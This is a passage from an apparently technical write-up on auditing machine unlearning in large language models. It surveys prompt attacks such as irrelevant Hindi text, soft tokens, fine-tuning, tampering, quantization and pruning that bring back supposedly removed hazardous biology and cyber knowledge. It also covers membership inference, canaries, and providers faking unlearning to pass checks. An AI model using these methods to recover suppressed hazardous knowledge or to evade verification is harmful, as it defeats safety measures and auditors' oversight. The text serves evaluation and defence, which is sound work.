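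Nobody seems to know why the Hindi text worked. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from key words in a question, so emphasising them can bring the answer back. That may explain some recoveries, but irrelevant Hindi text doesn't obviously emphasise the key words of an English question. Without a better explanation, an auditor can't predict which odd prompts to try.

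RMU held up best in the study by Jang and colleagues, who used a fixed set of prompts and multiple-choice biology questions. It did worst in the one by Gupta and colleagues, who kept rewriting their prompts and mostly asked for written answers about invented people. In that second study, RMU did best when the questions were multiple choice. The judge also wrongly counted at least one of RMU's answers as a leak when it claimed that a novelist was known for writing about computer programming. So an auditor shouldn't treat a method's good record on one test as evidence about another category of data or another style of question.

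Prompts that worked on one model may not help much with the next, either. When Gupta and colleagues compared which questions leaked under each pair of methods, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. They also translated the plain questions into seven languages, which produced few leaks under any of the four methods, with only 33 leaks in 1,116 responses (2.95%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the attack results because it is based on shared wording instead of the judge's score.

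An attacker will use whichever prompt style works, so a claim about what an attacker could do should rest on the best score across styles rather than the average. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore reports the highest accuracy that any of its prompting methods achieves. But taking the highest score favors lucky guesses. If an auditor tries 20 styles on 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses every time will score about 33% on its best style, assuming its guesses are independent across styles. The fair comparison is with a reference model's best score over the same 20 styles.

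### How auditors choose the questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write short factual questions to test a well-known model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, because no audit questions were published with it. They put each question to the original model and the unlearned one, and kept the 35 that only one of them answered correctly. For TOFU, they kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning, which left 16 about two authors and 80 about ten.

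An auditor can sensibly discard questions that the original model couldn't answer, because they can't show whether unlearning removed anything. Questions that both models answer correctly are the clearest evidence that unlearning failed, so an audit needs to keep them, although a study of whether special prompts can bring back lost answers can reasonably discard them. Small question sets also prove little. If the 16 questions were a random sample and the model failed on none of them, the exact version of the 3/n rule would still allow a failure rate of up to 17%.

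A model's answers can also depend on the direction of the question. The unlearned model answered that there was no such character when asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, but answered that Albus Dumbledore was the headmaster of Hogwarts when asked who he is. Its developers had trained it further on text in which they had replaced the Harry Potter keywords, but this had not removed the fact from its answer to the second question.

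Asking once may not be enough, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The team sampled 50 answers to each question at a setting that makes the model's choices more random. The Harry Potter model scored 0.434 on average, but 0.944 when only the best answer to each question counted. The second figure overstates what a user who doesn't know the answer could learn, because the user can't tell which of the 50 is right and the model may get a short answer right by luck. A best-of-50 score is more relevant to hazardous code, because an attacker can run all 50 programs and see which one works.

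*From Chaos to Clarity*, by Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), offers a more systematic way to write the questions. The team examined MUSE, an unlearning benchmark based on news articles and books, and found that its 100 test questions covered only 0.8% of the facts in the news and 7.1% of those in the books. Their system, LUCID, extracts facts from both the forget set and the data the model is supposed to keep. It records each fact as two things and a relation between them, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School". It then drops every fact that appears in both sets, and a language model writes roughly four questions for each remaining fact.

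For the news articles, this reduced 24,763 facts to 16,912 and produced 69,609 questions. For the books, it reduced 41,123 facts to 27,254 and produced 111,855 questions. Jiang and colleagues found thousands of remembered facts that the original tests had missed. Dropping the shared facts matters because a model could have learned them from the data it was allowed to keep, so correct answers about them don't show that unlearning failed. One of the paper's examples is that Orkney became part of Scotland in 1472, which a model could learn from many other sources. Leaving such facts in raised one measure of remembered content from 19.7% to 26.1%, which made unlearning look less successful than it was.

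With a list like this, the auditor can say exactly which facts the test covered, and if every fact on the list is tested, the results need no margin for sampling error. However, each fact is tested in only about four wordings, which could leave out one like the Hindi prompt. Also, LUCID drops a fact only if it appears in the same form in both sets, so the audit may still penalise a model for knowing a paraphrase it was allowed to learn.

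The approach works less well for hazardous cybersecurity. A questionnaire built from the developer's several thousand attack write-ups could cover every fact extracted from them and still omit the rest of the category. Many of those facts would also be the wrong thing to test. A model might no longer be able to name the company whose server had a certain flaw but still be able to find new flaws, and that skill doesn't break down into a list of relations between named things. To test it, the auditor needs practical tasks, such as giving the model a deliberately vulnerable server and seeing whether it can break in.

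### When an extracted answer proves nothing

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model contains information that the test itself supplied. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. With white-box access, an auditor can skip the tokens and feed in numbers directly, adjusting them step by step to make a chosen answer as probable as possible. Researchers call these inputs soft tokens, and some have used them to argue that unlearned models still hold the forgotten material.

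Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, attacked a Llama 2 model trained on the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset and versions of it that had unlearned some of them by seven different methods. They also ran the missing control by attacking the original Llama 2, which had never seen the authors. Forcing the right answer took an average of 2.95 soft tokens for the model trained on the authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned versions, and 3.07 for the original. None of the differences was statistically significant.

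The team then tried to make the model output strings of random characters, which almost certainly appear in no training set. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400.

A soft token for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. A random string of 150 characters, each chosen from 94 possibilities, contains about 983 bits. The input therefore has room for the whole string, and the optimisation presumably encodes it there. This is possible because the auditor has to know the string before starting the attack.

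The same reasoning helps separate good evidence of retained knowledge from bad. Irrelevant Hindi text contains no information about which biology answers are correct, so when it raises a score from about 30% to 57.3%, the extra correct answers must come from the model. A prompt that a program optimised separately for each known answer is much weaker evidence, because the prompt itself may encode the answer. Soft tokens have more room to do this than ordinary text, and Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that attacks limited to ordinary text may suit audits better. But a 50-token text prompt can still hold about 830 bits, enough to encode many phone numbers.

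### What output tests do well

Output tests are easy to run because they need only the access a customer has. An auditor can run the same prompts on many models and repeat them after every update.

Sampled outputs can also quickly refute a claim of removal. If the developer claims that nobody can get working attack code from the model, one prompt that elicits such code disproves the claim, provided that the prompt didn't supply the code. The auditor doesn't need a reference model for this, since the claim is absolute. To refute a relative claim about someone's personal data, the auditor has to show that a reference model would do worse. This is easy for a ten-digit phone number, which a reference model is very unlikely to guess, but hard for the birthplace of a man called Al-Kuwaiti, which it could guess from his name. If the model never recites anything from a person's record, the auditor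 has to use tests on individual records instead.

The behaviour claim is about outputs, so sampling tests it directly. The auditor can test the finished product, including its filters, on a random sample of real queries, and the 3/n rule then gives an upper bound on how often ordinary users get hazardous answers. Neither the weights nor the training records could supply that figure directly. The bound holds only while people keep asking the same sorts of questions, so the auditor has to draw a new sample if someone publishes a prompt that gets around the unlearning.

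## Testing whether particular records influenced the model

A model that never recites a patient's record may still have learned from it. If so, it will usually give the record's exact wording a somewhat higher probability than it otherwise would. Membership inference is a test for this difference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, with only black-box access to the model. One of the paper's datasets covered hospital discharges, where the answer is itself sensitive because a positive result reveals that someone was in hospital.

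An auditor can use the same test to check a claim that a model has unlearned particular records. If the unlearning succeeded, the records in the forget set should produce results similar to those for records the model never trained on.

### How the test works

The auditor first scores the record. The simplest score is the model's loss on the record, which training on it tends to lower. The loss alone is a poor guide, though. A standard discharge letter will have a low loss in almost any model, while a letter full of rare diagnoses and misspellings may have a high loss even in a model trained on it.

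Stronger tests therefore compare the model with reference models. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the auditor trains many models on random halves of a large collection of text, so about half the models train on any given record. The auditor then measures how the loss on that record varies among the models that trained on it and among those that didn't.

Suppose the losses average 2.4 with the record and 2.5 without it, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. If the audited model's loss is 2.35, that value is about 2.7 times as likely among models that trained on the record as among models that didn't. The auditor sets a threshold for this ratio and flags every record that reaches it. If all records behaved like this one, a threshold of 2.7 would flag about 31% of the records that were in the training data (the true-positive rate) and 7% of those that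 weren't (the false-positive rate). A higher threshold would lower both rates.

An auditor trying to clear a model has to worry about the 69% of training records that the test misses. If a record had a 50% chance of being in the training data before the test, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 43%. A positive result can also be weak evidence. If only one in a thousand of the tested documents was in the training data, fewer than one in 200 of the flagged documents will actually be training documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) says that anyone making a claim about a single document should report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and the share of flagged documents that would be true positives at a stated base rate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that this share falls from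 near-perfect to much lower levels when models generalise well and most of the tested records were not in the training data. It recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to identify individual training records in a single run.

### How well it works on language models

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member of the training set gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

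Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the most compute-intensive version of the experiment, training more than 4,000 reference models and using 128 for each attack. When they trained models in the usual way, going through the data once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for one with 85 million. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, scored 0.553. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

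At an AUC of 0.7, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members catches only about 6% of members, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Records are easier to detect when the model trains on them repeatedly. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

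Tests that don't use reference models need less compute, but their results on larger models are no better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best reached an AUC of 0.68. Scores rose as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion. Carefully selected mathematical text was much easier to detect than other kinds. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts that a model had processed by a given point in training with texts it had not yet reached. It found no statistically significant success for existing attacks, but it left out the kind that Hayes and colleagues used because of the compute required.

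An auditor can get a stronger signal by pooling records. Even with an AUC of 0.55, the average score of 1,000 members should exceed that of 1,000 comparable non-members by about four standard errors, if the scores are independent and both groups follow bell curves of the same width. But pooling also magnifies every other difference between the groups. If the non-members are newer or cover less familiar subjects, the model may give them lower probabilities for that reason alone. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, far more than any real signal they had measured.

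### Why a positive result is hard to prove

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this problem has no general solution. They consider a newspaper or author trying to convince a judge that a company trained a model on their work. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a company that had not done so.

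The relevant false-positive rate is the share of models that the test would flag if the developer had trained them in the same way but without the disputed article. The accuser would have to train such models to estimate this rate. But the accuser doesn't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and could hardly afford to repeat the training.

Accusers instead run the test on other articles that the developer can't have used. This measures the false-positive rate for those articles, which may differ from the rate for the disputed one. Suppose that half of all models trained without the disputed article have a very low loss on it, and that every model has a high loss on all other unseen articles. Testing the other articles would give a false-positive rate of zero, while the true rate for the disputed article would be 50%.

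Suitable substitutes are also hard to find. Articles from after the model's cutoff date mention later events, so a model may give them lower probabilities even if it never trained on the disputed article. An accuser can compare articles from just before and just after the cutoff, but this works only for that short period, and the developer may have collected that newspaper's articles long before the official cutoff. Another proposal is to compare the published article with the author's unpublished drafts. However, the final version is probably more polished, and other websites may have quoted it. A model trained on those websites would favour the published wording without having trained on the article.

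The word "cannot" in the title of "Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data" is too strong for an audit with the developer's help. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept that membership inference is sound when researchers control the data and can retrain the model. A cooperative developer could disclose the data and the training procedure, so the remaining obstacle is the cost of retraining, which may be affordable for a small model but hardly for a leading one. Unlike an accuser, an auditor trying to clear a model also needs to know how often the test misses records that did influence it. Measuring this requires models trained on the record as well as models trained without it.

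### Records planted at random

In reply, Zhang, Das and colleagues propose choosing the record at random from a known set of alternatives before the developer collects any data. For example, a news provider might attach a random nine-digit number to each article, with each of the billion possible numbers equally likely to be chosen. Researchers call such planted records canaries.

To test a model, the provider computes its loss on every possible number (or on a large random sample of them) and finds where the real one ranks. If the test flags the model whenever the real number is among the k lowest losses out of N alternatives, then

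false-positive rate ≤ k/N

In any model, at most k of the N numbers can rank among the k lowest. If the model has not trained on the real number, the draw is independent of the model, so the chance of having drawn one of those k is at most k/N. A rank in the lowest thousand of a billion would therefore occur by chance at most once in a million times. The provider doesn't need to know anything about the training data or train any reference models.

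This works only if the draw is random and the number doesn't affect anything else in the training data. The second condition would fail if other people quoted the number, so Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest using text that only a data-collecting program is likely to read, such as a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code.

Canaries can also test unlearning. Suppose an auditor plants 100 of them in the forget set before training. If unlearning removed their influence, about one should rank in the lowest 1% of its alternatives by chance. Twenty would be overwhelming evidence that unlearning failed. One or two would suggest that it worked on the canaries, but would be weak evidence that it worked on the documents around them, because a developer can easily recognise meaningless strings and remove only those. The method also can't test a model that was trained before the auditor could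 plant canaries.

### Auditing an unlearning procedure by repeating it

The influence claim compares the models that an unlearning procedure produces with models retrained without the data, using the numbers ε and δ. Membership inference can turn that comparison into a measurement. The auditor runs both procedures many times and applies the same test to every resulting model. Let TPR be the share of unlearned models that the test flags, and FPR the share of retrained models that it flags. Since the definition covers every set of models, it covers the set of flagged ones, so

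TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

If the test flags 50% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, so a claim that ε = 1 would be wrong. The true ε could be higher, because a better test might tell the two groups apart more often.

The auditor also has to allow for sampling error in the two rates. Even if the test classifies all n models of each kind correctly, the 3/n rule means either error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The largest ε the auditor can demonstrate is therefore roughly ln(n/3 − 1), so showing that ε is at least 5 would take about 450 models of each kind.

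*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes a test that gets more evidence from each run. The test divides a pool of records into batches and picks half of the batches at random. The developer's procedure trains on that half and then unlearns it, without using the other half. The auditor then examines the finished model and guesses which half each batch was in. If unlearning works well, the guesses should be little better than chance. With thousands of guesses per run, ten runs were enough for the simpler methods, after another 50 to calibrate the test.

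The team audited a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset and a small model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. For three methods with no valid guarantee for such models, the lower limits on ε were as follows, with a randomly chosen forget set for the images:

| Unlearning method | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating and subtracting the data's effect (Hessian-based) | 142.5 | 4.18 |
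| Further training on the retained data only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training to raise the loss on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.17 |

An ε of 5 is already too large to limit much, so the image results rule out any meaningful version of the influence claim. An ordinary accuracy check would have given little sign of this, because after further training on the retained data, the image model correctly classified 59% of the forgotten images, compared with 53% of new images.

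The Hessian-based method did worst on the images, although it has a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that the loss is convex (shaped roughly like a single bowl), which isn't true of neural networks. Two other methods have proofs that do apply to neural networks, and the audit found limits near zero for them.

But a lower limit near zero is not strong evidence of good unlearning. One of those two methods had a limit of about zero even when set to guarantee only ε = 100,000, which is no guarantee. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. On simple problems where the mathematics is easier, a procedure with a guaranteed ε of 10 still gave a lower limit of only about 2.5. The main audit also works only for δ = 0. It needs dozens of complete training runs, so an auditor of a large language model could at best apply it to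 a small model and hope that the result carries over.

### Passing the tests without removing anything

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer is honest. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that the honesty of companies offering unlearning is often questionable. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues divided existing checks into two types and devised ways for a dishonest provider to pass both while keeping the information it claimed to have removed.

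Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, made image classifiers return outputs that suggested unlearning had taken place, while leaving the internal computation that recognised the images unchanged. They tested these fakes against three checks, based on accuracy, on LiRA and on the difference between outputs before and after the supposed unlearning. On average, the checks accepted 97.0% of the fakes when the request was to remove a whole class of images, and 97.7% when it was to remove individual images. The experiments didn't include language models, but the weakness is general because the provider controls every output that such a check uses.

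Their alternative compares activations in the original and the supposedly unlearned model. It checks whether activations changed more for the forgotten images than for similar retained ones, and requires at least two of four measures to agree. For whole classes, it rejected 99.5% of the fakes and had an overall accuracy of 98.9%. For individual images, it rejected 99.8% of the fakes and had an overall accuracy of 94.9%.

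But incomplete unlearning can also change activations. In tests that removed only 75% of the requested images, the method still accepted the result 84.2% of the time when the request covered a class and 64.7% of the time when it covered individual images. The method also relies on the provider to hand over the genuine original model, and on the testing system to report that model's activations faithfully. A provider that passes has shown that it did something to the right data, which gives some protection against outright fraud.

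### A difference built in for the auditor

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that unlearning should leave a measurable difference between the original model and the unlearned one. For each answer, the developer compares the log-probabilities that the two models give each token and averages the differences. If this gap is large for the data someone asked to delete and near zero for everything else, the developer can show that person that it acted on their request. Tiwary and colleagues call this auditability. They rated eleven unlearning methods on auditability, forgetting, performance on retained data and resistance to membership inference, and none met all four criteria.

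If the gap is missing, they train the unlearned model further until the gap appears. They aim for an average difference of 6, which makes each token of a deleted answer about 400 times less probable than before.

Outsiders may notice this too, so the evidence that reassures the person who asked for removal can also weaken the privacy they wanted. Someone who sees a model behave oddly when asked about a particular person can infer that the model was once trained on that person's data and that they asked for its removal. For two of the methods, widening the gap raised the AUC of such an attack from about 0.6 to 0.76 and 0.80.

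To hide the gap, Tiwary and colleagues keep both models. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects the draft and tries again if the unlearned model gives it a much lower probability than the original model does. This lowered the attacker's AUC to between 0.61 and 0.65 for all eleven methods. However, the unlearned model only filters the original model's answers, so the deployed system still contains the deleted data and the knowledge claim is false for that system. Tiwary and colleagues warn that publishing the weights would create severe privacy risks.

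The gap is also weak evidence for the influence claim. It shows that the developer changed how the model responds to the data, but the claim requires the model to match models retrained without the data. A retrained model might well assign many of the deleted answers only slightly lower probability than the original model did, in which case a 400-fold drop would itself distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one.

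### From listed records to a category

Suppose a developer's training data contains 50,000 write-ups of server attacks. The developer finds 5,000 of them and completely removes their influence on the model. Those 5,000 pass every test in this section, while the other 45,000 still influence the model. The auditor can't use the 3/n rule to extend the result to the other 45,000, because the 5,000 tested are the documents the developer treated and not a random sample of what remains.

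The auditor could look for unlisted attack write-ups and test those. A flag would be informative even if that document was not in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests frequently flag records that only resemble something in the training data. They see this as a serious weakness in court, where the accuser must identify the exact record. It matters less when auditing for a category, since a record that closely resembles an attack write-up is probably another attack write-up. A result with no flags would still prove little, because the tests miss most records that were in the training data.

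Even a complete list wouldn't be enough, because other documents can convey the same content, as reviews do for a deleted novel. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on freely licensed text such as Wikipedia, with no excerpts from the Harry Potter books, will very likely assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the books' text. A naive membership test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books. Even if a perfect test correctly showed that it hadn't trained on any page of them, the model could still describe the plot.

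Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on an example and whether they could extract it from the model. A model can therefore reproduce a record word for word, given the right prompt, even when membership inference fails to detect that record.

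## Changing the weights to see whether knowledge returns

Output tests and membership inference leave the weights unchanged. An auditor with white-box access can also train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the missing knowledge returns. The problem is that this training can itself teach the model the knowledge. If the auditor trains the model on attack write-ups and it can then answer questions about them, it may have kept the knowledge all along or may have just acquired it.

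A relearning test avoids this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. The auditor lists facts that the developer claims to have removed, splits them at random into two groups, T and V, then trains the model on T and tests it on V. For example, T might contain the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975), and V the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Learning the first date doesn't help the model work out the second, so if it couldn't date Pac-Man before this training and can afterwards, the date was still in its weights.

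The test works best when unlearning has hidden both groups of facts in the same way, for example by making the model avoid correct answers on the whole subject. Training on T then makes the model give correct answers on V as well.

The retrained model's weights are close to the unlearned model's. Finding nearby weights that give the right answer proves little by itself, because anyone who knows the answer can train it into almost any model. Soft tokens failed as evidence for the same reason. The result counts as evidence only if the auditor retrained the model without using the answers in V.

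### The first results

The design comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They define removal using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, treated as random, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the information if

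I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Their example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948, the correct answer, or 1949. If it had begun in 1949, the unlearned weights should not have been predictably different. Nobody can test this counterfactual directly, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as an estimate. High accuracy means the weights still contain the information, and accuracy near chance means they probably don't.

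The researchers used four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, a filtered version of the WMDP questions, and the birth years of invented people. Llama 3 8B had learned the first three during its original training, and the researchers taught it the birth years. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on text the model should keep. After unlearning each set, they retrained the model on 628 of its questions and tested it on another 157. The main results cover only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material.

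For facts from the original training, retraining brought the unlearned models' accuracy on V to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining brought back most of the years even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

On the invented birthdays, RMU still failed, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. An earlier version of the paper had reported recovery on the birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some invented people appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they fixed the dataset, most of the recovery disappeared. They now warn that tests on facts taught in a later round of training may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. This is a problem for auditors because a reference model is easiest to obtain for invented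 facts.

### What kind of text brings knowledge back

Training on a small amount of loosely related text can restore knowledge even when the text is outside the forget set and doesn't contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) called this "benign relearning". In one experiment, they made a model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and then trained it on questions that mentioned only one of an author's books, "Promise by the Seine". The model then correctly named another of his books, "Le Petit Sultan". In another experiment, a model trained on Harry Potter excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger started producing her name again. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was light, and less often when it was heavier.

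Hu and colleagues also restored an unlearned model's answers to WMDP questions by retraining it on paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles. On one question about influenza, a GPT-4 judge gave the original model 8, the unlearned model 1 and the retrained model 8. However, the judge rated how relevant the answers were, so a wrong answer could still score well.

A benchmark called BLUR reported that training on text about the same subject brought back the most knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this advantage disappeared when every set of training text got the same number of training steps and was judged by its best score along the way. BLUR's sets had differed in size, so the models received more updates from some than from others. On Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters,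 even though it contains no information about the books. However, the score measured overlap in wording with the original model's answers, and some of that overlap could return just because the model had started writing normal sentences again.

Their experiment on TOFU is more convincing because it counted an answer as correct only if it contained an author's exact full name. They tried to recover these names by training the model either on other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. The questions worked consistently better, even though they never mentioned the target authors. In one case they restored forgotten names after a few updates, while facts about the target authors restored none.

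An auditor should therefore include training questions worded like those in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the forget set in many different ways before unlearning it made benign relearning much less effective. The paraphrasing may have removed more of the knowledge, or it may have hidden the knowledge from this kind of training.

### How current methods hold up

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. It tested each of 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, produced with eight unlearning methods, against 11 attacks. Five attacks searched for effective prompts, and the other six changed the model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from each method.

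| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

RMU, RR and PB&J had also withstood the prompts in the study by Jang and colleagues, so an auditor limited to prompts might have cleared all three. The training attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR, which its developers designed to resist further training, was the exception. But the TAR model could barely write fluent text. It scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original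 model, so it would be of little use as a product.

These results also matter for models whose weights stay private. The better of two training attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. An auditor can therefore use a relearning test as a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might extract, at least for models like these, which all came from the same original model.

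McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer method, K-FADE, in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. It aims to suppress unwanted outputs while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They tested whether further training would undo K-FADE, RMU and ELM, using 200 steps of eight examples each. The original model had scored 64.3% on the WMDP biology questions and the unlearned models about 30%, and the training reversed nearly all of that drop for all three methods. Ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE resisted training on Wikipedia better, but it did not withstand training on harmless biology papers.

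McKinney and colleagues also found a cheap repair for a company that keeps control of its weights. They recorded how much unlearning had changed each parameter, then added the same changes to the model after the attack:

θ_repaired = θ_attacked + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

This repair lowered the biology scores again, even for models trained directly on part of the forget set. It helps a company that lets customers train its model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip it.

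### Neurons that mask the answer

One explanation for such quick recovery is that unlearning adds something that blocks the answer and leaves the original knowledge in place. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this in models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The result is positive if the neuron makes the correct answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely.

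If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. For most methods, the larger change was that negative influences grew. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". Further training can disrupt them, and the answer then comes back. (Researchers can also try restoring selected neurons directly.)

Their own method, SSIUU, penalises the growth of negative influence during unlearning. They tested it by retraining unlearned Llama 3.2 models on a tenth of the forget set and asking about the remaining facts, on which the models had scored 0% before retraining. Accuracy rose to 68% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the forget set), 53% for the RMU model and only 15% for the SSIUU model.

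The low figures are hard to interpret without a reference model. Random guessing on this benchmark seems to give about 33%, so a model could go from 0% to 15% without having kept anything. The same problem affects the test that trained models on 1,000 harmless instructions. No Llama model scored above 33% afterward, although one Qwen model reached 64%.

### Recovery by compression

Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One way is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, only 16 with four bits. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.39. Both round to 0.4, so rounding undoes the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantization can bring back a substantial part of what a model had supposedly forgotten.

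Rounding the weights gives cleaner evidence of retention than retraining does, because it adds no information about the forgotten subject. An informal, unreviewed replication used TOFU's invented authors and also tested pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the correct answer. A reference model that had never trained on the forgotten authors scored 0.104, and the full model scored 0.992 before unlearning.

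| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Before compression, all three models scored below the reference model and would have passed a test that required only a low score. After 30% pruning, all three scored close to the full model. SimNPO had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods, which may be why 4-bit rounding undid less of its effect. Gradient difference had made many of its largest changes to weights close to zero, which pruning removes first.

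These results call for some caution because the write-up lists 450 authors in TOFU, which has 200, and reports no scores for a compressed reference model. Pruning seems unlikely to raise the score of a model never trained on these authors from 0.104 to above 0.9, but a rise to 0.112 or 0.124 could be an ordinary side effect of compression.

Compression can also make the problem harder to notice. Pruning the gradient difference model by 20% raised its general performance from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the reference model's 0.648. A developer who checked only general performance would have concluded that the model had improved. Auditors should test the compressed version if customers will use it, and the developer should not assume that results for one version apply to another.

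### The control

To interpret a relearning test, the auditor needs to know how a model that never had the knowledge would respond to the same training. Suppose an unlearned model scores 28% on the held-out cybersecurity questions, then 60% after brief training on other cybersecurity questions. Suppose also that the original model scores 70% after the same training.

In one case, the questions are about unrelated flaws in particular products. The auditor gives a reference model the same training, and its score rises from 28% to 30%. The training taught it almost nothing about the held-out questions, so the unlearned model's 60% must come mainly from knowledge it had kept.

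In another case, the questions are about general methods of attack, and many of the training questions explain ideas that the held-out ones rely on. The reference model, which has no hidden knowledge, rises from 28% to 58% after the same training, so the unlearned model's 60% is no longer evidence that it kept anything.

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 60/70, or 86%, in both cases. A better measure subtracts what the reference model learned:

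retained share = (A_U − A_R) / (A_O − A_R)

A_U, A_R and A_O are the accuracies of the unlearned, reference and original models after identical training. This gives (60 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 75% in the first case and (60 − 58)/(70 − 58) = 17% in the second. With 157 test questions, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the 2-point gap behind the 17% may be noise, but the 30-point gap behind the 75% is far too large to be noise.

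The auditor should also compare how quickly the models relearn. If both eventually reach 60%, but the unlearned model takes 20 steps and the reference model takes 400, the unlearned model probably kept something useful. Deeb and Roger criticise earlier tests based on relearning speed because those tests had no reliable standard for what counted as fast. A reference model provides one, provided that it is about as capable as the unlearned model and handles the question format equally well. The auditor should search equally hard for the best training settings for each model.

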